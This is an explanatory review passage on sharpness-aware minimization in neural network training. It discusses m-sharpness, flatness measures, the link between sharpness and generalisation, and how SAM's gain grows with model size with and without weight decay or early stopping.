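The group size m can greatly change the measured sharpness. Suppose there is one weight, set to zero, and two training examples with losses 1 + w and 1 − w. The average loss is 1 wherever the weight moves, so the sharpness over both examples is zero. With m = 1 and ρ = 0.1, the two examples get perturbations in opposite directions and each loss rises by 0.1, so the 1-sharpness is 0.1. Splitting the examples into smaller groups can never lower the measure, because each group gets its own worst perturbation.

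Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested whether this matters for accuracy. They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and a ResNet-34 on CIFAR-100 in four ways:

- with plain SGD
- with a random perturbation at each step
- with the worst perturbation for the whole training set
- with the worst perturbation for each batch of 128 examples

Only the per-batch version improved test error substantially. Random perturbations helped marginally.

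The upper bound on error that Foret and colleagues used to motivate SAM does not explain this result. The proof covers random perturbations. Replacing a random perturbation with the worst one only loosens the bound, and using a separate worst perturbation for each batch loosens it further. The bound is therefore loosest for per-batch SAM, the only one of the three perturbation methods that works well.

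Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested two simple explanations for the benefit of small groups. The first is that a single ascent step finds the worst point more accurately with fewer examples. A single step did fall short on large groups, in one case raising the loss only about a tenth as much as 100 steps did. But training with ten ascent steps instead of one did not noticeably improve test error.

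The other explanation is that small groups help because of batch normalisation, which rescales a network's internal signals using statistics from the current group of examples and is known to regularise more when the group is small. But small groups still gave a clear improvement when batch normalisation was replaced with group normalisation, which does not depend on other examples.

They also found networks that were flatter but less accurate. A network trained with SAM on batches of 1,024 had lower 128-sharpness than one trained with SGD on batches of 128, but its test error was higher, at 6.80% against 6.17% on CIFAR-10 and 28.31% against 25.06% on CIFAR-100. All the networks fitted their training data perfectly and used the same weight decay. When SAM and SGD used the same batch size, the method with lower m-sharpness also had lower test error.

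### What SAM selects in a simple network

Andriushchenko and Flammarion suggest that SAM lowers some other quantity, which goes along with sharpness only some of the time. They identified such a quantity in diagonal linear networks, which are linear models with an unusual parameterisation. Each coefficient is a difference of two squared weights:

β = w₊² − w₋²

The task is sparse regression, where there are many more coefficients than training examples but only a few of the true coefficients are nonzero. Infinitely many sets of coefficients fit the training data exactly. Earlier work showed that which of these gradient descent reaches depends on the size α of the starting weights. A large α leads to coefficients with a small sum of squares, spread over many inputs. A small α leads to coefficients with a small sum of absolute values, which tend to be sparse and so predict better on this task.

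Andriushchenko and Flammarion prove that SAM reaches the solution that gradient descent would have reached from smaller starting weights:

effective α ≈ α · exp(−ρΔ)

When each example has its own perturbation, the average value of Δ is typically about the training loss summed over the whole run. When all n examples share one perturbation, it is about 1/n of that. For example, if there are 100 examples and ρ times the summed loss is 0.5, SAM behaves as if the starting weights were 39% smaller with individual perturbations, but only 0.5% smaller with a shared one. In the simulation, individual perturbations clearly lowered the test loss, while a shared perturbation did about as well as plain gradient descent.

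The result does not show how sharp the final solution is. This version of SAM also stays at any weights that fit every example exactly, because all the gradients there are zero, so its advantage comes entirely from the path that training takes. The proof assumes full-batch training with infinitely small steps and ignores terms in ρ², so it may not carry over to an image classifier.

In real networks, SAM matters most at the end of training. On CIFAR-100, Andriushchenko and Flammarion found that switching from SAM to SGD at any point in the first 70% of epochs gave about the same test error as using SGD throughout. Switching from SGD to SAM for roughly the last 10% of epochs clearly lowered test error, and the final weights lay in the same loss basin as the SGD weights. This fits the idea that SAM moves the weights to a flatter part of the basin. It also fits the path explanation, since Andriushchenko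 and Flammarion argue that the loss accumulated over the last epochs can be enough to have an effect.

### When the flattest solution is a bad one

Flatness could still be enough for good accuracy, even if some sharp solutions are also good. *Sharpness Minimization Algorithms Do Not Only Minimize Sharpness To Achieve Better Generalization* (Wen, Li and Ma, 2023) tested this on a task simple enough to prove results about. Each input is a list of d numbers, all +1 or −1, and the label is the product of the first two. In the experiments, d was 30, so there were about a billion possible inputs, and the networks trained on 100 of them.

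They asked whether all the flattest solutions that fit the training data also work on new inputs, and whether SAM finds one that does. They used two-layer networks of ReLU neurons, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. They measured sharpness as the trace of the Hessian, which is the sum of its eigenvalues, and trained with SAM on one example at a time.

| Network | Do all the flattest solutions work on new inputs? | Does SAM's solution work? |
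|---|---|---|
| No bias | Yes | Yes |
| Simplified batch normalisation | Yes | Yes |
| With bias | No | No |
| Simplified layer normalisation | No | Yes |

Without a bias, the flattest solutions must have small weights, which limits how complicated a function the network can compute. The number of training examples needed then grows only slightly faster than d. For simplified batch normalisation, the proof needs a more carefully arranged training set, but SAM also found a good solution without that arrangement.

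A bias is a constant added to a neuron's input, so the neuron can switch on at a threshold other than zero. With biases, Wen and colleagues could build a network that memorises the training set by giving each example its own neuron, which switches on for almost nothing else. The network outputs zero for all other inputs, so it is right on only 100 of the billion possible inputs. They also built a four-neuron network that solves the task. Both networks are among the flattest possible solutions.

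The two can be equally flat because of what the trace measures. Once the network fits the training data exactly, with squared loss, the trace is

(2/n) Σ ‖∇f(xᵢ)‖²

where f is the network's output and the sum runs over the n training examples. This depends only on how strongly the outputs for the training examples react to small weight changes. The outputs for other inputs do not enter the formula. Both networks reach the smallest value that the formula allows.

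On the network with biases, SAM reached a much flatter solution than gradient descent with weight decay, but its test performance was much worse and began to decline after 4,000 epochs.

In networks with simplified layer normalisation, which divides each example's hidden activations by their overall length, the memorising solution is still among the flattest. Wen and colleagues therefore expected SAM to fail again, but it generalised almost perfectly. They repeated the experiment with a cap on the size of the first layer's weights, in case SAM was lowering sharpness by making them larger, and got the same result. Something other than low sharpness must be leading SAM to the good solution, and they do not know what it is.

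These are small networks on an artificial task, so they do not show how often an image classifier would end up at a flat minimum that generalises poorly. But they show that flatness is not a sufficient explanation in general, even for networks that differ only by a bias term.

### Rescaling the weights

Rescaling a network's weights can also change its sharpness without changing its predictions. Doubling the input to a ReLU neuron doubles its output, so multiplying the weights that feed into a ReLU layer by a positive number and dividing the weights that come out of it by the same number leaves every prediction unchanged.

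A network that multiplies its input by u and then by v, trained on one example whose input and target are both 1, has the squared loss (uv − 1)². Every point on the curve uv = 1 gives the same predictions, but the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian there is 2(u² + v²), which is 4 at (1, 1) and about 200 at (10, 0.1). When normalised SAM moves along this curve to the flattest point, it greatly reduces the sharpness without changing any prediction.

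*Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* proves this more generally. For a ReLU network with one hidden layer, almost any minimum can be rescaled into an equivalent one with an arbitrarily large top eigenvalue. The paper also considers flatness as the volume of the surrounding region where the loss stays nearly constant. That volume is infinite for every minimum, so by this definition all minima are equally flat.

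The objection shows that raw curvature cannot determine accuracy, but ordinary training may not produce such lopsided weights, and comparisons between networks trained with similar settings may still be informative.

One reply is to use adaptive sharpness, which lets each weight move in proportion to its magnitude. In the example above, the corresponding eigenvalue is 4 at every point on the curve. *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2023) shows that adaptive sharpness is unaffected by the main rescalings possible in ResNets and vision transformers.

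Relative flatness, another such measure, combines the curvature in one layer, usually the last, with the size of that layer's weights. *An accurate flatness measure to estimate the generalization performance of CNN models* (2026) develops a flatness measure for convolutional networks, whose shared weights change the geometry of the loss. *Fisher-Geometric Sharpness and the Implicit Bias of SGD toward Flat Minima* (2026) suggests that SAM-like methods should measure distance between weights using Fisher information, so that the distance reflects how much the predictions change.

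These measures still depend on how confident a classifier is. If a network already fits its training set, scaling up its last layer pushes both the loss and adaptive sharpness towards zero without changing any predicted labels. Andriushchenko and colleagues therefore also computed sharpness after rescaling the network's outputs to a standard size.

### Does sharpness predict test accuracy?

The evidence on modern networks is mixed at best. *Flatness and Generalization* (2026) reports that a 2020 study found a strong correlation between flatness and accuracy in most cases, while Andriushchenko and colleagues found one only for particular combinations of architecture and dataset.

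The 2020 study used convolutional networks on small image datasets. Andriushchenko and colleagues measured adaptive sharpness on larger models and tasks:

- They compared 56 ViT-B/16 models trained from scratch on ImageNet, with test errors from 21.8% to 37.2%. Correlation between sharpness and test error was close to zero or negative, so in some comparisons the flattest models had the highest errors.
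- They compared 72 versions of CLIP, a model pre-trained on images and text, most of them fine-tuned on ImageNet. Sharpness did not identify the most accurate ones. On altered test sets, such as sketches, flatter models did consistently worse.
- They compared 50 copies of the language model BERT that differed only in the random seed for fine-tuning. Correlations with test error were at most 0.04, even on a test where the models' errors ranged from 45% to 95%.

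They then trained 200 ResNet-18s and 200 small ViTs on CIFAR-10, varying the learning rate, data augmentation and SAM's ρ, and kept only models with at most 1% training error. Among ResNets with the same augmentation, flatter models were clearly more accurate. Across all the ResNets, the rank correlation between flatness and accuracy was 0.30 or −0.36, depending on whether the outputs were rescaled. The ViTs showed no strong positive correlation, even among models with the same augmentation.

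The learning rate probably explains part of why flatness correlates with better accuracy in ResNets trained from scratch but worse accuracy in pre-trained models such as CLIP. Higher learning rates correlated with lower sharpness in both architectures. They often help when a ResNet is trained from scratch, but they can damage a pre-trained model's useful features.

Comparing SAM with its base optimiser keeps the rest of the training recipe fixed, so it is most like comparing ResNets trained with the same augmentation. Flatness could therefore still explain some of SAM's gain on ResNets, even though it does not predict accuracy across different recipes.

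Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Yannakoudakis (2025) made this comparison directly in *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima*. They trained ten networks per condition with and without SAM, using the same starting weights and data order. These are their results for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. Higher values mean a sharper minimum for both sharpness measures, including relative flatness.

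| Training | Test accuracy | Fisher–Rao norm | Relative flatness |
|---|---|---|---|
| No regularisation | 72.0% | 0.032 | 34.6 |
| No regularisation, with SAM | 79.4% | 0.107 | 75.1 |
| Augmentation | 88.6% | 3.94 | 2,903 |
| Augmentation, with SAM | 90.8% | 5.57 | 4,971 |

SAM made the networks more accurate and also sharper by both measures, though not in every case. On Tiny-ImageNet without other regularisation, SAM raised accuracy from 50.3% to 53.7% while the Fisher–Rao norm fell from 0.479 to 0.427.

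Mason-Williams and colleagues argue that sharpness partly reflects how complicated a function the network has to learn. In one experiment, they trained small networks to separate two rings of points and moved the rings closer together. Every network classified the test points perfectly, but sharpness rose as the gap narrowed.

Confidence may also explain the higher values with SAM, because both measures shrink towards zero as a network becomes more certain of its correct answers on the training set. In the 1,000-epoch runs by Andriushchenko and Flammarion, the final training loss was 0.0034 with SAM and 0.0013 with SGD, so SAM fit the training data slightly less closely. Mason-Williams and colleagues also found that SAM made the networks' confidence match their accuracy better. The higher values do not contradict the lower top eigenvalues that Deng and Pang measured, because curvature in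 the sharpest direction can fall while a measure that combines curvature in many directions with the size of the weights rises.

The strongest recent evidence that flatness matters comes from changing it deliberately. In *Flatness is Necessary, Neural Collapse is Not*, Han, Adilova and colleagues (2025) first trained a small transformer on modular arithmetic, where a network can memorise its training examples long before it gets new ones right, a delay known as grokking. Relative flatness (on this measure, higher means sharper) stayed high during memorisation and dropped steeply at about the time the network began to generalise.

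Han and colleagues then added a penalty that pushed networks away from flat solutions. Generalisation came later, even for ResNets on CIFAR-10, ViTs on ImageNet and pre-trained language models, which do not normally show such a delay. They conclude that relative flatness is potentially necessary for generalisation, provided the training examples are representative of new data.

This experiment is better evidence of cause than a correlation, although the penalty may have disrupted training in other ways. It also doesn't show that SAM helps by flattening networks, because forcing a network to be unusually sharp can delay generalisation even if making an ordinary network somewhat flatter brings little benefit.

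## Does the gain grow with the size of the model?

The gain from SAM usually grows as a network gets wider, as long as the training recipe limits overfitting. On most tasks it grows by less than a percentage point. The main evidence comes from Shin and colleagues, who trained eight kinds of network at several sizes, both with SAM and with its base optimiser. Shin, Lee and Lee, in *Effects of Overparameterization on Sharpness-Aware Minimization*, had already reported a larger gain for overparameterised networks in a preliminary study.

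### Eight tasks at several sizes

Shin and colleagues made each network larger by widening it, which means adding neurons or convolutional filters, or lengthening the internal representation of each word. Doubling the number of filters in a ResNet-18 roughly quadruples its number of weights, because each layer connects every input channel to every output channel. They tried three to ten widths per task and averaged results over three random seeds. They tuned ρ separately for each size, using a grid of 5 to 11 values, and kept the other settings fixed within each task.

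| Task | Network | Number of weights | Base optimiser | Top of the gain scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic regression | Two-layer network | 10,000 to 100,000 | SGD | 0.08 (loss) |
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | Three-layer network | 61,000 to 5.4 million | SGD | 0.2 points |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18 | 45,000 to 179 million | SGD | 1.2 points |
| ImageNet | ResNet-50 | 2 million to about 39 million | SGD | 0.6 points |
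| Part-of-speech tagging, Ancient Greek | Transformer | 5.5 to 51 million | AdamW | 1.0 points |
| Sentiment of film reviews | LSTM | 0.5 to 15 million | SGD | 1.0 points |
| Properties of molecules | GCN | 0.2 to 2.7 million | Adam | 0.6 points (average precision) |
| Atari game Breakout | Five-layer convolutional network | 0.4 to 6.7 million | Adam | 200 (game score) |

(Part-of-speech tagging means labelling each word as a noun, verb and so on. An LSTM is an older type of network that reads a sentence one word at a time.)

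The last column gives the highest mark on each plot's gain axis, so it is only a rough guide to the largest gain. The 39 million for ImageNet is estimated from the number of filters, because the labels on that plot list one size twice.

The gain tended to rise with model size on all eight tasks. SAM's own results also improved with size, so the gain didn't grow only because the baseline got worse. Some of the gains are tiny, such as 0.2 points on MNIST, which is 20 of the 10,000 test digits.

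The clearest numbers are for CIFAR-10, where Shin, Lee and colleagues (2023) reported a gain of about 0.3 points for a ResNet-18 with 45,000 weights and about 1.0 point for versions with more than 11 million. These figures come from *The Effects of Overparameterization on Sharpness-Aware Minimization*, an earlier version of the same paper. The standard ResNet-18 has about 11 million weights, so most of the growth happened among networks smaller than the standard one. The larger gains appeared at sizes where the training loss was close to zero.

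The gain seems to grow more steeply with model size when measured as the share of errors that SAM removes. The smallest ResNet-18 reached roughly 83% accuracy at best, so a gain of 0.3 points removed about 2% of its errors. In an independent experiment, *µP2* (Haas, Xu and colleagues, 2024) trained a ResNet-18 at four times the standard width, and SAM raised its accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 96.04% to 97.00%, which removed 24% of the errors.

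The way Shin and colleagues chose ρ probably raises SAM's scores a little. They picked the best ρ using the same validation data as for the reported scores, so SAM had several attempts and the base optimiser had only one. This should raise SAM's score at every model size, so it is unlikely to explain why the gain grows. For tagging, sentiment and Breakout, they also kept the best validation score from the whole run for both SAM and the base optimiser.

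Weight decay seems to be necessary for the gain to grow with model size on only some tasks. The recipes for synthetic regression, molecules and Breakout did not use it, but on CIFAR-10 the growth stopped when Shin and colleagues removed it. In tagging, the growth stopped when they removed early stopping.

The eight tasks also probably don't all involve networks that are overparameterised in the strict sense of being able to reach zero training loss. The gain grew with model size on ImageNet, but the ResNet-50s there were smaller than the ResNet-152 that Chen, Hsieh and Gong trained, whose training loss stayed well above zero. So the gain can probably grow with size well before a network can fit its whole training set.

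### More solutions to choose from

The first of two explanations that Shin and colleagues propose is that SAM can only pick a flatter solution if there are several to choose from. A network with barely enough weights for its task has few ways to reach a low training loss, so SAM and SGD reach similar solutions. A larger network has many solutions of varying sharpness, and SAM can find the flatter ones.

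They illustrated this with networks that have one input, one output and a single hidden layer of 5, 10, 100 or 1,000 ReLU neurons. The output of such a network is a curve made of straight segments, with at most one bend per neuron, so its complexity is easy to see. They trained each network with SGD and with SAM at ρ = 0.2, using six randomly chosen data points per step. They report that the larger networks allowed SAM to find simpler and flatter solutions.

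Fitting a curve to a few points is very different from training an image classifier, and having more solutions to choose from does not guarantee a better one. Some of the extra solutions may be flat and still wrong on new data, like the memorising networks that Wen, Li and Ma constructed. The explanation therefore also assumes that most of the flat solutions SAM reaches generalise well.

### A larger perturbation radius

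The second explanation is that larger networks work best with a larger ρ, which makes SAM's effect stronger. A short calculation shows why ρ controls the strength. Take unnormalised SAM, whose ascent step is ρ∇L(w). For small ρ, the gradient at the shifted point is approximately

∇L(w) + ρH∇L(w)

where H is the Hessian. This is exactly the gradient of

L(w) + (ρ/2)‖∇L(w)‖²

SAM behaves roughly like SGD on a loss with an added penalty on large gradients, and ρ sets the strength of the penalty. With random batches, the penalty applies to each batch's gradient. Shin and colleagues take this argument from a mathematical model of SAM by Compagnoni and colleagues (2023).

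The best ρ tended to increase with model size on both MNIST and CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-10, the three widest ResNet-18s did best with ρ = 0.2, even though the grid went up to 1.0.

Shin and colleagues explain the increase by counting weights. The perturbation ε has length ρ, so the squares of its entries add up to ρ². If the network has d weights, the mean squared change per weight is

ρ²/d

With a fixed ρ, the typical change to a weight shrinks as the number of weights, d, grows. A network with 100 times as many weights needs a ρ ten times as large to keep the typical change the same.

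Their own results can be used to check this. The square root of ρ²/d gives the typical change per weight at the best ρ:

| Weights in the ResNet-18 | Best ρ | Typical change per weight |
|---|---|---|
| 45,000 | 0.01 | 0.000047 |
| 11.2 million | 0.2 | 0.000060 |
| 179 million | 0.2 | 0.000015 |

The best ρ rose by a factor of 20 from the smallest network to the standard one, while the typical change per weight stayed about the same, as the argument implies. From the standard network to the widest, the best ρ stayed the same and the typical change per weight fell to a quarter. Keeping that change constant would have required a ρ of about 0.8. The grid included 0.5 and 1.0, but neither beat 0.2, so something else must limit ρ in very wide networks.

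One possible limit is that SAM can get stuck at weights that are not a minimum of the training loss if ρ is too large, as *Sharpness-Aware Minimization Can Hallucinate Minimizers* describes. SAM stops moving whenever the gradient at the shifted point is zero. If the uphill step lands on the top of a hill, the gradient there is zero even though the original weights are on a slope.

### Which weights does SAM perturb?

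The ρ²/d argument averages over all weights, but SAM does not perturb them equally. The perturbation points along the gradient, which can be much larger in some layers than in others, and changes in some layers affect the output more.

Suppose the last layer of a network adds up n signals from the layer before, each about 1 in size and multiplied by its own weight. The gradient with respect to those weights points in the same direction as the vector of signals, so moving the weights a distance ρ along it changes the output by ρ times the vector's length, or about ρ√n. A fixed ρ therefore has a larger effect on the output as the network gets wider, even though it changes each weight less.

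Haas and colleagues worked out the consequences for fully connected networks in the limit of infinite width n. They considered a single radius for the whole network that shrinks with width as ρ/nᵈ (here d is an exponent, not the number of weights):

- If d is less than ½, the perturbation makes the output blow up.
- If d is greater than ½, the perturbation stops having any effect and SAM turns into SGD.
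- If d is exactly ½, SAM effectively perturbs only the last layer.

In a sufficiently wide network, most of the benefit of standard SAM should come from the last layer, however well ρ is tuned. A practitioner could save nearly all the extra computation by computing the first gradient for that layer alone, but might lose accuracy compared with perturbing every layer properly.

Their remedy, µP², gives each layer its own radius, scaled so that each layer's perturbation has a steady effect as width grows. It builds on µP, a set of rules for scaling the initial weights and learning rates with width. On CIFAR-10, they trained three-layer fully connected networks with widths of 256, 1,024 and 4,096. SAM improved significantly on SGD only when it used layerwise radii, and the same ρ and learning rate then worked best at every width. They also trained vision transformers on ImageNet for 100 epochs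 at three widths. The layerwise version again had the same best ρ at each width, and it had a large gain over AdamW.

The choice made little difference for the wide ResNet-18, after tuning:

| Initial weights and learning rates | Perturbation | Test accuracy | SAM gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | One radius | 97.00% | 0.96 |
| µP | One radius | 97.19% | 0.93 |
| µP | Layerwise (µP²) | 97.23% | 0.97 |
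| µP | Normalisation layers only | 97.34% | 1.08 |

Perturbing only the normalisation layers, which hold a small share of the weights, worked at least as well as perturbing all the layers. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that SAM's effect depends on how much it changes the average weight.

The infinite-width theory implies that a single radius ρ should shrink as a fully connected network widens, whereas Shin and colleagues found that the best radius rises and then levels off. The theory assumes a fixed training time and batch size, and does not cover accuracy on new data. Haas and colleagues also found that ordinary fully connected networks and ResNets sometimes have the same best ρ at every width after many epochs, which their theory does not predict.

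Some evidence also suggests that the gain does not grow with model size. Haas and colleagues note that Andriushchenko and Flammarion saw the benefit of SAM shrink at large widths with standard initialisation and learning rates. Andriushchenko also co-wrote the eight-task study. It is unclear which difference between the experiments explains the opposite trends.

### Depth, sparsity and linearisation

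Adding layers does not increase the gain as reliably as widening them. Shin and colleagues varied the number of 1,000-neuron hidden layers in the MNIST network and the number of blocks per stage in the CIFAR-10 ResNet-18. The gain grew with depth on MNIST but not significantly for the ResNet. They suspect that different ways of deepening a ResNet, such as adding blocks or adding layers within a block, affect training differently.

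Foret and colleagues found that the gain grew with depth on ImageNet. After 200 epochs, it was twice as large for ResNet-152 as for ResNet-50. These networks share a design and differ mainly in depth, so the weak result on CIFAR-10 may not hold for ResNets in general.

The sparsity experiments separate the effect of width from that of the number of weights. Shin and colleagues started with a wide ResNet-18 and removed connections before training until it had the same number of weights as a narrow one, about 701,000. At the most extreme setting, they removed 94% of the standard network's weights. The gain was about 0.4 points for the narrow network with all its connections, and 0.8 to 0.9 points for the wide one with connections removed.

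So the gain roughly doubled without any increase in the number of weights. The best ρ did not change consistently with sparsity for this network either, so a larger radius does not explain the result. The result fits the first explanation better if a wide, sparse network has a more varied set of solutions than a narrow, dense one, but they did not measure that variety directly. However, on MNIST, the best ρ did vary with sparsity for networks with 61,000 weights.

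In the later experiment, the network gets wider as it gets sparser, and SAM's gain rises. In the preliminary study, the gain falls as the network gets sparser, but there the width is fixed, so removing connections reduces the number of weights.

Another candidate explanation is linearisation. The weights of a very wide network may move so little during training that its output is almost a linear function of them. To see whether this was what helped SAM, Shin and colleagues kept the number of weights fixed and forced a VGG-11, a convolutional network, into that regime on CIFAR-10. They used the loss

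‖f(x) − y/α‖²

where f(x) is the network's output, shifted to start at zero, and y is the target. With a large α the targets are tiny, so very small weight changes are enough to fit them and the network stays nearly linear. At α = 1,000, with ρ = 0.001, both methods trained an almost linear network, and SAM's accuracy was more than 10 points below SGD's.

Linearisation therefore does not explain the gain. There is also reason to expect SAM to help little in the linear regime. If the output is exactly linear in the weights and the loss is squared error, the Hessian is the same everywhere, so no minimum is flatter than another. This explains a gain of zero but not a loss of 10 points. In the earlier version of the paper, SAM with larger values of ρ did not reach the linear regime even when α was large.

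Shin and colleagues also checked whether SGD with stronger ordinary regularisation could match SAM. They trained ResNet-18s of four sizes with five strengths of weight decay. SGD did not outperform SAM at any size, and strong weight decay lowered SGD's accuracy in the larger networks.

### What the theory covers

Several theorems describe SAM in wide networks, but they do not compare its accuracy with SGD's, so they cannot explain why the gap widens. Shin and colleagues prove that, for a network with one hidden layer of ReLU neurons, SAM can reach a test loss of ε if the number of neurons is at least proportional to 1/ε. On a small regression task with 1,000 training examples, SAM's test error kept falling as they added neurons, but the same could be true of SGD.

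They also prove that SAM, like SGD, lowers the training loss quickly when a network is large enough to fit every example. Under some smoothness conditions, the expected loss shrinks by at least a constant factor at each step. With ρ = 0 the result reduces to the known rate for SGD, and the guaranteed rate gets slower as ρ increases. The theorem is about training loss, so it doesn't establish whether SAM's gain in test accuracy grows with model size.

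Sun and Lin (2026), in *Generalization of Sharpness-Aware Minimization with Interpolating Neural Networks*, derive a bound on the gap between test loss and training loss. They study classifiers with two classes and one hidden layer, and train only that layer's weights. If the layer is wide enough, the expected gap after T steps on n examples is at most of order

g²/n + 1/T

where g is how far the weights must move from their starting point to reach a very small training loss. The required width grows with the fourth power of g. Beyond that width, the number of neurons does not appear in the bound, so the bound does not predict that a still wider network generalises better.

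The theorem also allows ρ = 0, where SAM is plain gradient descent, so it applies equally to the method SAM is meant to improve on. The radius ρ can be at most 1/(ηT²), among other conditions. For 1,000 steps with a learning rate of 0.1, that limit is 0.00001, a thousand times smaller than the best ρ for the smallest ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10.

Shin and colleagues acknowledge that they have no exact theory of the trend. They ran most of their experiments on a single graphics card with 24 gigabytes of memory, and their largest network had 179 million weights. In the earlier version of the paper, they left open whether the gain keeps growing in far larger networks because they lacked the computing resources to test this.

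## What happens to the gain without weight decay or early stopping?

Without weight decay or early stopping, the gain from SAM can stop growing with the size of the network. Shin and colleagues removed each safeguard once, training a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 without weight decay and scoring a part-of-speech tagger without early stopping. They also trained a small vision transformer, which overfits easily because it has few built-in assumptions about images. In all three tests, the gain no longer increased as they added parameters.

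SAM still helped. The tagger's gain seems to have been much larger without early stopping. The ResNet-18's gain was smaller without weight decay, but still reached a peak of about 0.8 points.

### A ResNet-18 without weight decay

The usual recipe for this network is 200 epochs with SGD as the base optimiser and a weight decay of 0.0005. The learning rate drops tenfold after 100 epochs and again after 150. With this recipe, the gain rises from 0.3 points at 45,000 weights to at least 1.0 point at 11 million. An earlier version of the study, *Analyzing Sharpness-aware Minimization under Overparameterization* (Shin, Lee and colleagues, 2023), reports a slightly higher gain of 1.2 points at 11 million weights.

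When Shin and colleagues set weight decay to zero, the gain from sharpness-aware minimisation no longer increased with network size. They trained the network at six widths, from 45,000 to 45 million weights, leaving out the widest network of their main experiment, which has 179 million.

The gains appear only in plots, so any figure taken from them is approximate. The scale runs from 0 to 0.8 points, compared with 0.3 to 1.2 points with weight decay. It is marked every 0.2 points, with no marks below zero, so SAM may have tied with SGD at some width, but SGD never beat SAM by a clear margin.

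These scales also suggest that weight decay helps SAM more than SGD. At 11 million weights, SAM's gain over SGD was at least 1.0 point with weight decay and not much more than 0.8 points without it. Removing weight decay therefore lowered SAM's accuracy by roughly 0.2 points more than SGD's, and possibly by a wider margin.

The ResNet-18 also became less accurate beyond 11.2 million weights, according to the 2023 text, and Shin and colleagues suspect overfitting. The 2025 version gives the same figure for the vision transformer instead. This looks like a slip, because the standard ResNet-18 has 11.2 million weights, while the nearest vision transformers in the study have 3 million and 13 million. Only one ResNet-18 in this test is larger than the standard one, so the evidence for the drop comes from a single network size.

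### A part-of-speech tagger without early stopping

For this test, Shin and colleagues used the same five sizes of Ancient Greek tagger as in their main experiment. The smallest represents each word with 128 numbers and the largest with 640. The sentences come from Universal Dependencies, a multilingual collection of texts with grammatical labels.

Each run takes 75,000 steps with AdamW, on batches of 64 sentences. That makes 4.8 million sentences, far more than the annotated corpus holds, so the network trains on each sentence many times. The learning rate rises for the first 8,000 steps and then falls in proportion to the inverse square root of the step number. The researchers kept weight decay at 0.1 for this test.

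Normally they check the tagger's accuracy on validation data every 1,000 steps and report the best of the 75 results. This has the same effect on the score as early stopping, even though training continues to the end. Without early stopping, the score is the accuracy at the end of the run.

Removing early stopping can leave training unchanged and affect only which score is used, whereas removing weight decay changes every training step and produces a different network. Shin and colleagues group both as cases of insufficient regularisation, but the two tests concern different things.

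With early stopping, SAM's lead over AdamW rises from almost zero for the smallest tagger to just over one point for larger ones. Without it, the lead no longer increases with size, but SAM is ahead at every size, since the plot's scale is marked from 1 to 4 points and does not include zero. The largest lead is close to four points, roughly four times the largest lead with early stopping.

### A vision transformer trained from scratch

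In the third test, Shin and colleagues removed no regularisation. They replaced the ResNet-18 with a vision transformer, trained it on CIFAR-10 from scratch, and checked whether the gain grew in the same way.

The network has six layers and cuts each 32 × 32 CIFAR image into 64 patches of 4 × 4 pixels. The six sizes range from about 60,000 to 51 million weights. As the internal representation of a patch grows from 32 to 1,024 numbers, the number of attention heads grows from 1 to 32.

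The gain did not keep growing here either. According to the 2023 text, the gap between SAM and SGD narrows beyond the second-smallest network in the series, which has 209,000 weights. The plot's scale runs from 0 to 2 points, so the transformer's largest gain from SAM was bigger than the ResNet-18's.

This test is harder to interpret than the other two because it differs from the ResNet-18 test in several ways. It uses a different architecture, and its weight decay is 0.0001, a fifth of the ResNet's. The base optimiser, SGD, is a weak baseline for transformers, and this may account for part of SAM's lead here.

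A more direct test would keep the vision transformer and add protection against overfitting, for example by pre-training it or distorting its training images more strongly. If the gain then grew with size, the lack of protection would be the likely cause. The current result could be due to overfitting or to some other property of transformers.

| Test | Missing safeguard | Weight decay | Weights (millions) | Scale of the gain, usual recipe | Scale of the gain in the test |
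|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | Weight decay | 0 | 0.045 to 45 | 0.3 to 1.2 points | 0 to 0.8 points |
| Tagger, Ancient Greek | Early stopping | 0.1 | 5.5 to 51.3 | 0 to 1 point | 1 to 4 points |
| Vision transformer, CIFAR-10 | Built-in assumptions about images | 0.0001 | 0.06 to 51 | No equivalent | 0 to 2 points |

### How the gain can shrink, hold or grow while both models overfit

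When both models overfit, the gain depends on which of them loses more accuracy. Suppose each model reaches its best accuracy partway through training and then loses some of it by the end. The two gains are related by simple subtraction:

gain at the end = gain at the best check + (accuracy the base model lost − accuracy the SAM model lost)

The numbers in the next table are invented. In each case AdamW peaks at 90% and SAM at 91%, so the gain with early stopping is always 1.0 point.

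| Invented case | AdamW at the end | SAM at the end | Lost by AdamW | Lost by SAM | Gain at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAM overfits more | 88.0% | 88.4% | 2.0 | 2.6 | 0.4 points |
| Both overfit equally | 88.0% | 89.0% | 2.0 | 2.0 | 1.0 point |
| AdamW overfits more | 86.0% | 90.0% | 4.0 | 1.0 | 4.0 points |

All six models end up worse than they were at their best. Reporting only the gain would hide this and make the last case look like the strongest evidence for SAM.

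The same arithmetic explains how a gain can be large and still fail to grow with size. These numbers are invented too:

| Invented tagger | Gain at the best check | Lost by AdamW | Lost by SAM | Gain at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 0.1 points | 4.0 | 1.1 | 3.0 points |
| Medium | 0.5 points | 5.0 | 2.5 | 3.0 points |
| Large | 1.0 point | 6.0 | 4.0 | 3.0 points |

With early stopping, SAM's gain is ten times as large for the large tagger as for the small one. Without early stopping, the gain is three points at every size. As the tagger gets larger, SAM improves peak accuracy by more but reduces overfitting by less, and the two changes cancel out.

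Something like this probably happened in the real tagging test. SAM's largest gain over AdamW was close to four points at the end of training, but its gain at the best check was little more than one point at any size. At some size, AdamW must therefore have lost nearly three points more than SAM between its best check and the end. SAM's final accuracy can't be higher than its best, so AdamW's accuracy must have fallen by nearly three points or more.

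This is fairly good evidence that the tagger overfit, provided that both scores come from runs with the same settings. If Shin and colleagues chose a different ρ for the test without early stopping, the difference between the scores is only approximate. SAM evidently overfit less than AdamW did, at least at that size.

The evidence for overfitting is weaker for the ResNet-18. A 45-million-weight network that does worse than an 11-million-weight one may be overfitting, but the learning rate or number of epochs may also no longer suit the larger network. Telling these explanations apart would require accuracy curves over the whole run, with and without weight decay.

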